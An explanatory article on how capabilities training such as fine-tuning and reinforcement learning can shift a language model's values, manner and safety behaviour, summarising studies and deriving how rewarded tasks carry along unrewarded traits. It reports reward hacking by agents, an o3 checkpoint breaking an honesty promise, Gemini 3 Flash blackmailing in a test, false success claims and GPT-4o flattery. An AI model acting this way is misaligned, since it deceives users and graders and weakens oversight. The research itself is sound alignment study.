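# Alignment drift and persona drift during capabilities training

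## What are the stages of training, and what can drift between them?

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first train a network to predict text, then train it to follow instructions, decline certain requests and keep a recognisable character. At some point they also train it to solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and other areas where a computer can check the work. Every stage adjusts the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs, so a later stage can change behaviour the model learned in an earlier one, even if nobody intended it.

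Alignment training aims to give a model the values, conduct or character its developers intend, and capabilities training aims to make it better at tasks. A model's persona is the consistent character it presents, including its manner, stated values and habits of conduct. Drift is an unintended change in values or persona between an earlier and a later version of the same model. Researchers look for drift by comparing checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on some measurable tendency in their outputs, such as flattery or honesty about failure. This kind of drift is a change in the model's weights, unlike the drift of a chatbot that slips out of character during a long conversation and starts afresh in the next.

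The concern predates today's methods. According to *HarmRLVR* (2025), Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even simple finetuning, which is further training on new examples, could bypass the safety guardrails of aligned models.

### One model from start to finish

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes their history unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

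Pretraining came first and took most of the computing time. The network processed about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and code. At each position, training raised the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the data. Developers call the result a base model. It can imitate a great many authors but has no default personality, because nothing so far makes it favour one of them. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is asked "What's the capital of France?" and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of similar questions are common in its data.

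Midtraining kept the same objective but changed the data. The team selected 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Training on another 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, extended the length of text the model could handle. All training after this point is called post-training.

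The next stage was supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. During SFT, a base model starts to answer questions instead of continuing them. Olmo 3 Think trained on about 2.25 million examples, mostly mathematics, code and instruction following. Other language models generated many of the responses. About 86,000 of the examples, just under 4%, came from safety datasets.

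The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had 40 contractors rank responses and trained the model towards the kind they ranked highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually involves a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict the human choices. Ettinger and colleagues used a cheaper related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. It takes pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. In their 200,000 pairs, the chosen answers came from a strong model and the rejected ones from a much weaker model of the same family, so the pairs mostly taught better reasoning. Developers have traditionally used preference training to bring models closer to human values, but here it served largely as capabilities training.

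The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes them more or less likely according to a score. The program, model or person that assigns the score is called the grader. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is an automatic check. For mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 grader compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For code, it ran tests. General chat has no such check, so another language model scored each response between 0 and 1.

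The arithmetic is short. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an advantage equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on whether the sum was right.

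Two details of this stage are relevant to drift. The roughly 105,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. The team also left out the KL penalty, a training term that discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from a reference model's, and noted that dropping it is now common practice. The algorithm still limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, but no term in the objective keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint over many updates.

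The usefulness of a verifiable reward also depends on how well the program checks for the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that if the program tests a proxy instead, the model will end up optimising the proxy. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is usually called reward hacking.

### Where the alignment training goes

Olmo 3's explicit safety data came before RL. Other developers arrange the stages differently, and NVIDIA used several arrangements within one year. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR across many kinds of task, then a separate software engineering stage, and finally RLHF to improve instruction following and general interaction quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that combined safety and chat with mathematics, code and terminal work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running RLVR and RLHF jointly, with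 each sample sent to either an automatic verifier or a reward model.

According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, instead trained an "agentic expert" and an alignment expert separately, then merged the two by on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes its own answers and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of the relevant expert. Neither expert's training strictly follows the other's, but the merge is another point at which something could change.

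Developers often choose the order of stages for practical reasons. The recipe for *Rufus-Air* (2026) orders them roughly by how easily a model can hack the reward, from hardest to easiest. Mathematics and coding come early, and RLHF comes last because a learned preference score is the easiest to exploit. Its developers call the sequence "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal". Similarly, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three RL stages devoted almost entirely to checkable reasoning, followed by a final behavioral stage for general chat and style.

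Outsiders can only partly reconstruct these sequences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) lists agentic training before RLHF in one sentence and after it about a page later. Developers disclose even less about how they train persona. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert defines character training as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner, and so fixes a stable base persona in the weights. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models in 2024, but according to Lambert, the public literature had barely explored it by mid-2026. Outside researchers who find a change between two commercial releases will therefore often be unable to tell which stage produced it.

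### Refusals, stated values, manner and conduct

"Alignment" covers several things that researchers measure separately, and these need not move together.

Refusals are the easiest behavior to count. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Drift could lead a model to comply with more harmful requests or to refuse more harmless ones.

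Stated values are the positions a model takes when a prompt asks about a contested or value-laden matter. The clearest evidence that they can change while refusals barely change comes from *Thomson* (2026), a project to adapt open-weight models for "sovereign AI". The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated value-laden responses from neutral ones, and removed it from the weights as the first of two steps. After both steps, the answers had moved a long way towards the constitution the researchers had chosen, while refusals had fallen by 0.8%. This change was deliberate, so it is not drift, but it shows that a stable refusal rate is weak evidence of stable values.

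A model's manner and character can change while its refusals stay the same. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* compares how versions of one small Llama model, each finetuned towards a different personality, answer the question of where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but every version declines. Manner can also change unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, tuned partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, that flattered people excessively and encouraged bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days, after its offline evaluations and A/B tests had failed to catch the problem. The cause was a signal of user approval, so the episode gives little evidence about the effects of mathematics or coding rewards, but it shows that ordinary tests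 can miss a large shift in persona.

Conduct in agentic work is what a model does when it has a task to finish, often with tools and over many steps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studies checkpoints from the capabilities-focused RL run behind OpenAI's o3 model. It includes a coding test in which the model has explicitly promised to be honest and can complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint that had learned from researcher-written documents that the grader rewards finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, close to the rate before it had seen any such documents. The checkpoint had received no safety training, so the figure does not describe a released product. A questionnaire about honesty would presumably have recorded the promise but not that the model broke it.

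The Olmo 3 results allow a rougher comparison across the stages of one model. After the first release, the team extended its RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 and published scores at each point.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
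| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The safety score rose by almost 15 points during the extra RL, while the chat score fell by five, back to where it had been after SFT. That drop is well outside the run-to-run variation of about 1.2 points that Ettinger and colleagues measured on the chat benchmark, though a chat score is only a loose proxy for manner. With a single run and no comparison model, it is hard to say why safety improved. One possibility is that the general chat data included some safety prompts, since the team drew part of it from an older collection that contained them. Still, the table shows that more capabilities training doesn't always lower everything that alignment training had raised.

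### Longer reinforcement learning

Drift matters more now mainly because developers do so much more RL. When post-training consisted of SFT and a brief round of preference training, relatively little training came afterwards that could change the result. The extension of the Olmo 3 RL run alone took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with about 1,500 for all the trial runs for the model's SFT stage. Most RL computation goes into generating answers, so these figures overstate how much more RL changed the weights, but the extended model went through three times as many RL updates as the version the institute first released.

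Reflection trained Beam with RL on a far larger scale, using 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. The model generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in that time, and Reflection reports that its capabilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. Scores were also still rising when the Olmo team stopped for lack of computing power. Developers therefore have good reason to run this stage for longer, and each extension adds more updates after any earlier alignment training.

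The tasks have changed too. Beam's RL covered software engineering, terminal use, web search and professional office work as well as mathematics. A model that operates a computer has more ways to earn reward improperly than one that only solves math problems. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) lists some that researchers have studied in agents, including writing the expected test results directly into the code and taking harmful actions to get the task reward.

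Developers accept that one stage of RL can damage the skills that an earlier stage taught. *GLM-5* (2026) warns of "cumulative degradation" when a model is optimised for distinct objectives in sequence, and describes a final round of distillation from the earlier checkpoints to recover what the model has lost. Values and persona could plausibly suffer in the same way, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that, under plausible assumptions, RLVR can improve reasoning without degrading safety.

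## Does ordinary capabilities training wear away earlier alignment?

To find out whether capabilities training wears away earlier alignment, researchers need to compare one model before and after that training. Comparing commercial releases isn't enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) scored several OpenAI models on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the totals rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. But OpenAI presumably changed its alignment training over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend what effect capabilities training had by itself.

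A fair test also needs a control, such as a second copy of the earlier checkpoint trained for just as long on different data or with a different method. The extended Olmo 3 run had no such control, so its rising safety score was hard to explain. The test also needs several evaluations, because different alignment scores agree less than one might expect.

### How far alignment scores move together

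Jagadeesh and colleagues collected scores for 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, reward hacking, flattery and factual accuracy. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The average was 0.107. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the models 10,000 times. 95% of the shuffled averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the agreement between evaluations was small but above chance.

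Some pairs of tests agreed strongly, including two that measure whether a model notices that it lacks the information to answer. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks did not agree strongly, even though both measure reward hacking.

The team also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as evidence that some broad tendencies lie behind many of the scores, but they caution that 13 models from one developer is a small sample. General ability also explained part of the agreement between scores. The average correlation fell to 0.063 once the team removed what mathematics, science and coding scores could predict. Even if the 28.2% is taken at face value, more than 70%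 of the variation lies outside the main component, so a model could improve on most alignment tests and get worse on one that matters.

These correlations compare finished models with one another. For drift, it is more useful to know whether different measures change together during training. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *CapTrack*. They trained seven models further in several ways, measured how much a wide range of abilities and habits changed, and correlated the changes. The median absolute correlation was 0.21, and two-thirds of the pairs were below 0.3. So the pattern in *Thomson*, where one measure barely changed while another changed a lot, is probably common.

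### Stated values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked one kind of alignment, a model's stated values, through each step of post-training. They used Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

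The average of these probabilities over all the questions and answers on topic *T* is the model's value on that topic, written *v*(*T*). Drift magnitude for a stance *s* is the difference between two checkpoints:

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest point.

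SFT changed values substantially and early in training. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, its probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Each model moved towards the most common stance in its data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The datasets' developers wanted to teach instruction following and had no particular values in mind.

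Preference training came next, using two popular datasets and three algorithms: DPO, PPO (the traditional algorithm for RLHF, here with a KL penalty), and SimPO (a relative of DPO without a reference model). Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused minimal drift or none, but their figures are somewhat more mixed. With the UltraFeedback dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than the shift Alpaca had caused on immigration. On abortion, however, no stance moved by more than 0.13.

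The researchers suspected that values had moved so little because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets take much the same position and differ mostly in style and length. To check, they had a larger model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked one side as preferred. Training the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive answers raised its support on immigration by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO. Its support didn't change under PPO, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. When they weakened that penalty, PPO moved values further. So preference training can change values substantially if the paired answers express different values and the algorithm lets the model change enough.

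This evidence has two limits as a test of erosion. The SFT runs started from base models, so they are better evidence of how values first form than of how well existing values survive further training. The experiments also did not include RL with verifiable rewards. Still, they make it plausible that a developer who trains on ordinary instruction data after alignment training will unintentionally shift the model's stated values.

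### Default behavior after specialist training

The *CapTrack* experiments come closer to a test of erosion, because all seven models had already been through their developers' post-training. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 4 to 80 billion weights. Thede and colleagues trained them further on legal or medical material, using SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or both in sequence. They compared each model with its starting version on tests adapted from 28 benchmarks. The tests covered what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions.

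SFT did more damage than DPO in all three areas. A control experiment matched the training conditions to rule out different data as the explanation. In that experiment, the average score fell by about 2.7% under DPO and 12.66% under SFT.

Users would easily have noticed the changes in default behavior. After SFT on legal data, a combined measure of how much the models wrote dropped by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, but only 3.4% for Qwen. Use of bullet points, tables and emojis fell by similar amounts. The team also tested incomplete requests by cutting the final question off a long prompt. SFT made Llama and Gemma models more likely to refuse these prompts, and their scores fell by 17.5% and 54.9%, respectively. DPO was gentler on average, but it still reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% for Llama models and 1.1% for Qwen.

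Some of this may be harmless. Thede and colleagues point out that a law firm may prefer short, uniform answers, and that many models whose default behavior had changed a lot could still do the tasks when prompted well. But standard benchmarks would have missed much of the change. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, while its performance across other languages fell by 16.4%.

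Larger models were not consistently more stable. The same amount of general instruction data caused about as much drift, though in different places, so the legal subject matter was not the cause. Two methods that limit how far the weights can move reduced the drift, but they also reduced how much the model learned about law. One trains a small set of added weights, and the other averages the new weights with the old.

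Almost all of this evidence concerns training on imitation and preference pairs. In a preliminary extension, three of the models were trained on about 41,000 legal examples with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average, as in the Olmo 3 formula. The average decline was around 4%, much closer to the decline under DPO than under SFT, although the Llama model lost more on instruction following and output format. The reward came from a learned model of legal quality, so this experiment didn't test RLVR either.

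### Why imitation can move a model further

All training stages adjust the same weights, so an update that makes a correct proof more likely also slightly changes the output for other prompts, and nothing in the proof data corrects these side effects. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reproduced it in a three-layer network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When they trained the network further on the digits alone, it became worse at classifying the clothing.

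Shared weights explain why forgetting happens at all. The difference between SFT and RL comes from where the training answers originate. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the two methods minimise:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

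In SFT, the answers come from an outside source, π<sub>β</sub>, such as a person or another model. In RL, they come from the model itself, and *A* is the advantage from the Olmo 3 example. This kind of RL, called on-policy, can only reinforce answers the model already gives occasionally, whereas SFT can train it to give answers it would almost never have given.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong in the remaining 30%. Both methods are correct. Idealised RL removes most of the errors and leaves the balance between the methods alone, which gives roughly 85% A, 14% B and 1% wrong. Now suppose instead that the model imitates a teacher who always uses method B, and ends up at 1% A, 98% B and 1% wrong. Accuracy is 99% in both cases. We can measure how far each has moved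 from the original model π₀ with the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

This comes to 0.78 for the RL model and 3.25 for the imitator. The imitator moved about four times as far to reach the same accuracy, and the extra movement did not make it more accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with RL (GRPO). The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six existing benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following. For a given level of skill on the new task, the RL models scored almost as well on these benchmarks as before training, while the SFT models scored worse.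 The gap was widest for mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops on the benchmarks.

The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model would forget, whichever method had trained it. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71% in the language models. The researchers also found evidence that forgetting depends on the set of answers the model learns to give rather than on the RL algorithm itself. In the toy network, they could calculate which correct labels would move the model least from its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. An RL method that reinforced correct answers without penalizing wrong ones still kept the model close to its starting point.

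If the same mechanism applies to alignment, it would help explain the results for stated values and default behavior. A model trained to imitate WildChat copies GPT-3.5's neutrality and manner along with its answers, whereas rewarding correct mathematics lets a model keep its own way of writing.

But *RL's Razor* mostly measured skills. Of its six benchmarks, only the one for truthfulness is closely related to alignment, and none tests whether a model deceives its user to finish a task. A small average change could hide a large change in a behavior that rarely comes up. The paper also compares the methods at equal skill on the new task, so its results don't imply that a model will stay close to its starting point through an RL run as long as Beam's.

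### Refusals after reasoning training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* tests more directly whether RLVR weakens refusals. It compares Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. The evaluation used 1,418 prompts from five collections, including requests for hate speech, physically dangerous instructions and questions on polarising topics. One automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another classified each response as harmful or not. The paper reports that RLVR improved reasoning while refusals held steady or got stronger.

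The comparison has some weaknesses. Several of the models were base models before RLVR, so they had no safety training to erode. The most informative runs started from Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Two of these runs used 7-billion-weight models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code, and a third trained a 32-billion-weight model on mathematics. At the larger size, the researchers could also compare RLVR with two SFT reasoning models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, that had the same starting point. But other groups had released those models, so the training data differed as well as the method.

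The researchers' RL runs were also mild by current standards. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and stopped early. The accompanying proof that safety will not change assumes a KL penalty and a reward that is statistically independent of safety. The Olmo 3 team left out the KL penalty, and we can't assume independence when an agent can earn reward by cheating.

The same paper's introduction cites earlier studies with less reassuring results. Qi and colleagues found that simple finetuning eroded safety even when the examples were harmless. In two studies from 2025, by Kassianik and Karbasi and by Huang and colleagues, safety eroded as models trained for task rewards, with RL alone or combined with SFT. The results may differ partly because "reasoning model" is used for systems with very different training histories. *RL's Razor* would lead us to expect more forgetting in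 a model that imitated another model's long solutions before its RL.

Developers' own training runs tend to suggest that earlier alignment is stable. Olmo 3's safety score rose during extended RL, and OpenAI observed that most chat alignment scores rose during an RL run without safety training. But chat prompts reveal little about how a model behaves in agentic work, including whether it has begun to adapt its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

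### How much do the later stages change in a commercial model?

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through SFT. The researchers made the SFT-only versions by training the pretrained models on the company's usual SFT data. The released versions had also been through RL and the rest of post-training.

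The evaluations measured unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, choices in written dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm without editing the script that timed it. The team also ran automatic checks for unwanted behavior on responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. On most measures, the SFT-only models scored about the same as the released ones. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The researchers were surprised by the result and warn that it may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

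This is good evidence that the later stages together left those scores roughly unchanged. It is weaker evidence that capabilities RL has no effect, because the released models may also have received safety training after SFT, and the effects of the two could have cancelled out. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested another explanation, that the company's safety RL might be ineffective. Another reader asked for the pretrained models' scores, which are needed to tell how much SFT itself contributed.

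SFT can also carry forward the effects of RL on an earlier model, because developers often use one model's outputs as training examples for the next. Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, traced three odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, expressing distress after repeated criticism, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

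The researchers trained the pretrained Flash model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 SFT data and varied only the source of the answers. The model acquired the date confusion and the blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not from the original Olmo answers, which came from other developers' reasoning models. Distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers, so a single "Gemini personality" probably doesn't explain all three behaviors.

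Removing the obvious examples hardly helped. About 5% of the prompts led one of the models to play a role. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the blackmail, and swapping the two sources removed it. But the blackmail remained when the team deleted the role-play prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others. The same happened with date confusion and the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Google DeepMind has not established why. Perhaps milder signs of the trait remain in the other answers, or perhaps the model infers what sort of assistant would have written them.

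Capabilities training on another model's solutions can therefore introduce traits that no inspection of the examples would reveal. It also makes the effects of SFT and RL harder to separate. If RL gives a model some habit and its developer then uses that model to write SFT data, the next model may show the habit before it undergoes any RL.

### Results by type of training and behavior

With ordinary datasets, the largest documented changes were in stated values and default manner, and they came from imitation training. Preference training shifted stated values more, by 0.53 in one case, but only when researchers had written the preference pairs to differ in values. On-policy RL changed models less than imitation did in experiments that compared the two, but those experiments measured older skills and refusals. None of them included a long RLVR run from an aligned checkpoint with values or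 persona measured against a control.

| Training | Models | Behavior measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instruction data | Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, 3–8 billion weights | Stated values | Large, early shifts towards the stance of the data | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Preference training on standard pairs | The same models after SFT | Stated values | Mostly small shifts, up to 0.27 on climate change | Bhatia and colleagues |
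| SFT on legal data | Seven instruction-tuned models, 4–80 billion | Length and amount of detail | Down 36–39% for Llama and Gemma, 3% for Qwen | Thede and colleagues |
| DPO on legal data | The same seven models | Refusal of unsafe requests | Down 7% for Llama, 1% for Qwen | Thede and colleagues |
| RL on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, without a KL penalty | Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct | Older skills | Almost unchanged; SFT caused clear losses | Shenfeld and colleagues |
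| RLVR on mathematics or code | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion | Responses to harmful requests | Safety held or improved | *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* |
| All post-training after SFT | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Safety, dilemmas and cheating on code | Close to the SFT-only models | Google DeepMind |

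## How can a reward for solving tasks change a trait it never mentions?

A grader that only compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer does not measure flattery. Training with it can still make flattery more common, because RL raises the probability of the whole successful answer, including any flattery in it. If successful answers are on average more flattering than failed ones, the model will tend to become more flattering.

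### How selection changes a trait

To find the size of this effect, take a single prompt and let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. The grader gives that answer a reward *r*(*y*). Another number, *s*(*y*), records how much of the trait the answer shows. It might be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, and it has no part in the reward. An idealised RL update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

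$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

Here π′ is the model after the update, η is the step size, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Let ω(*y*) = π′(*y*)/π(*y*) be the factor by which an answer's probability changed. The average of ω under the old model is 1, so the change in the average trait is

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = \text{Cov}_\pi(\omega, s)$$

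This is exact. For a small step, ω is approximately 1 + η(*r* − E[*r*]), which gives

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[s] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}_\pi(s, r)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward, negative if they tend to earn less, and zero if trait and reward are uncorrelated. For a trait that is either present or absent, it has a simple form. If a share *p* of answers have the trait, and answers with and without it earn average rewards of *a* and *b*, then

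$$\text{Cov}(s, r) = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

The formula doesn't require the trait to cause success. Flattery and correct algebra may both come from a style of answer that the model learned from patient tutors. Selection would then increase the flattery even if flattery didn't help the model get the algebra right.

When training uses many prompts, the update only moves probability between answers to the same prompt, so a trait's change depends on its covariance with reward within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a model uses emojis mostly on easy questions. Easy questions earn more reward, but that alone won't make emojis more common, because answers with emojis can only take probability from other answers to the same questions.

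The independence assumption in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* makes the covariance in the formula zero, so selection has no effect. Whether the assumption holds depends on the grader. Suppose a coding agent fails a task and then either admits the failure or claims success. If the tests catch every failure, both responses get a reward of 0 and selection favors neither. If the grader sometimes accepts a false claim but never accepts an admission, false claims get more reward on average and become more common.

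### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have used the same arithmetic since 1970, when George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a model in training:

$$\Delta T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

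*T*<sub>t</sub> is the average level of the trait at training step *t*. The population consists of prompts paired with answers, and ω<sub>t</sub> corresponds to an organism's reproductive success relative to the average. The covariance, which also appears in the derivation above, is the selection term. The other term, transmission, covers changes in each individual's trait, as when offspring differ from their parents.

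The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text. For example, an answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. The term can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait inside the network, because the same text may produce different internal activity after an update.

Soubki and colleagues call the indirect effect "trait hitchhiking" and compare it with a Soviet breeding experiment. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues also compare the effect with the male widowbird's half-metre tail feathers, but this comparison is less apt. In the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully, so females were apparently selecting for the tail itself.

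### One example with very different outcomes

A single update usually has a tiny effect. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers, and answers with it succeed 60% of the time while others succeed 50%. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so with η = 0.1 the first update raises the trait from 10% to about 10.09%. The effect of hundreds of updates depends on what else the model can learn.

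First, let the model train repeatedly on one fixed problem, and let each possible answer be reinforced separately. Training gradually eliminates the wrong answers, whether or not they have the trait, and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. The trait's final share is therefore its share of the correct answers:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.06}{0.51} \approx 11.8\%$$

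Now suppose that every update uses a fresh problem. The trait keeps its ten-point advantage on each one, and the model cannot learn anything that carries over to the next problem except how often to show the trait. It is easiest to follow the trait's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which each update raises by about

$$\eta(a - b) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

The log-odds start at −2.20 and reach about 2.80 after 500 updates, which corresponds to a share of about 94%.

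The two results differ because the trait loses its advantage only on the fixed problem. There, the model soon answers correctly almost every time, with or without the trait, so the gap between *a* and *b* closes, the covariance falls to zero, and the trait stops spreading. With fresh problems, the gap never closes, and the model's success rate rises only from 51% to about 59%, entirely because it shows the trait more often.

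More generally, when the model can adjust only the frequency of the trait, the trait's log-odds rise by η times the sum of its advantages over all the updates so far. A real run probably falls between the two extremes, since training on thousands of problems also improves the model's general skill. If that improvement halves the trait's advantage every 100 updates, the trait's frequency levels off at about 32%.

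| Updates | One fixed problem | Fresh problems, constant advantage | Fresh problems, advantage halves every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 11.8% | 23% | 19% |
| 220 | 11.8% | 50% | 26% |
| 500 | 11.8% | 94% | 31% |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable after ten updates, so a short trial run would be a poor guide to how far a trait will eventually spread.

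Selection on a fixed problem can also be stronger than this. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have the trait, and the problem is so hard that those answers succeed 5% of the time and the others 0.5%. The trait then appears in about 53% of the correct answers, and training raises it to that level. Hard problems, where few approaches work, can therefore change a model's habits much more than easy ones.

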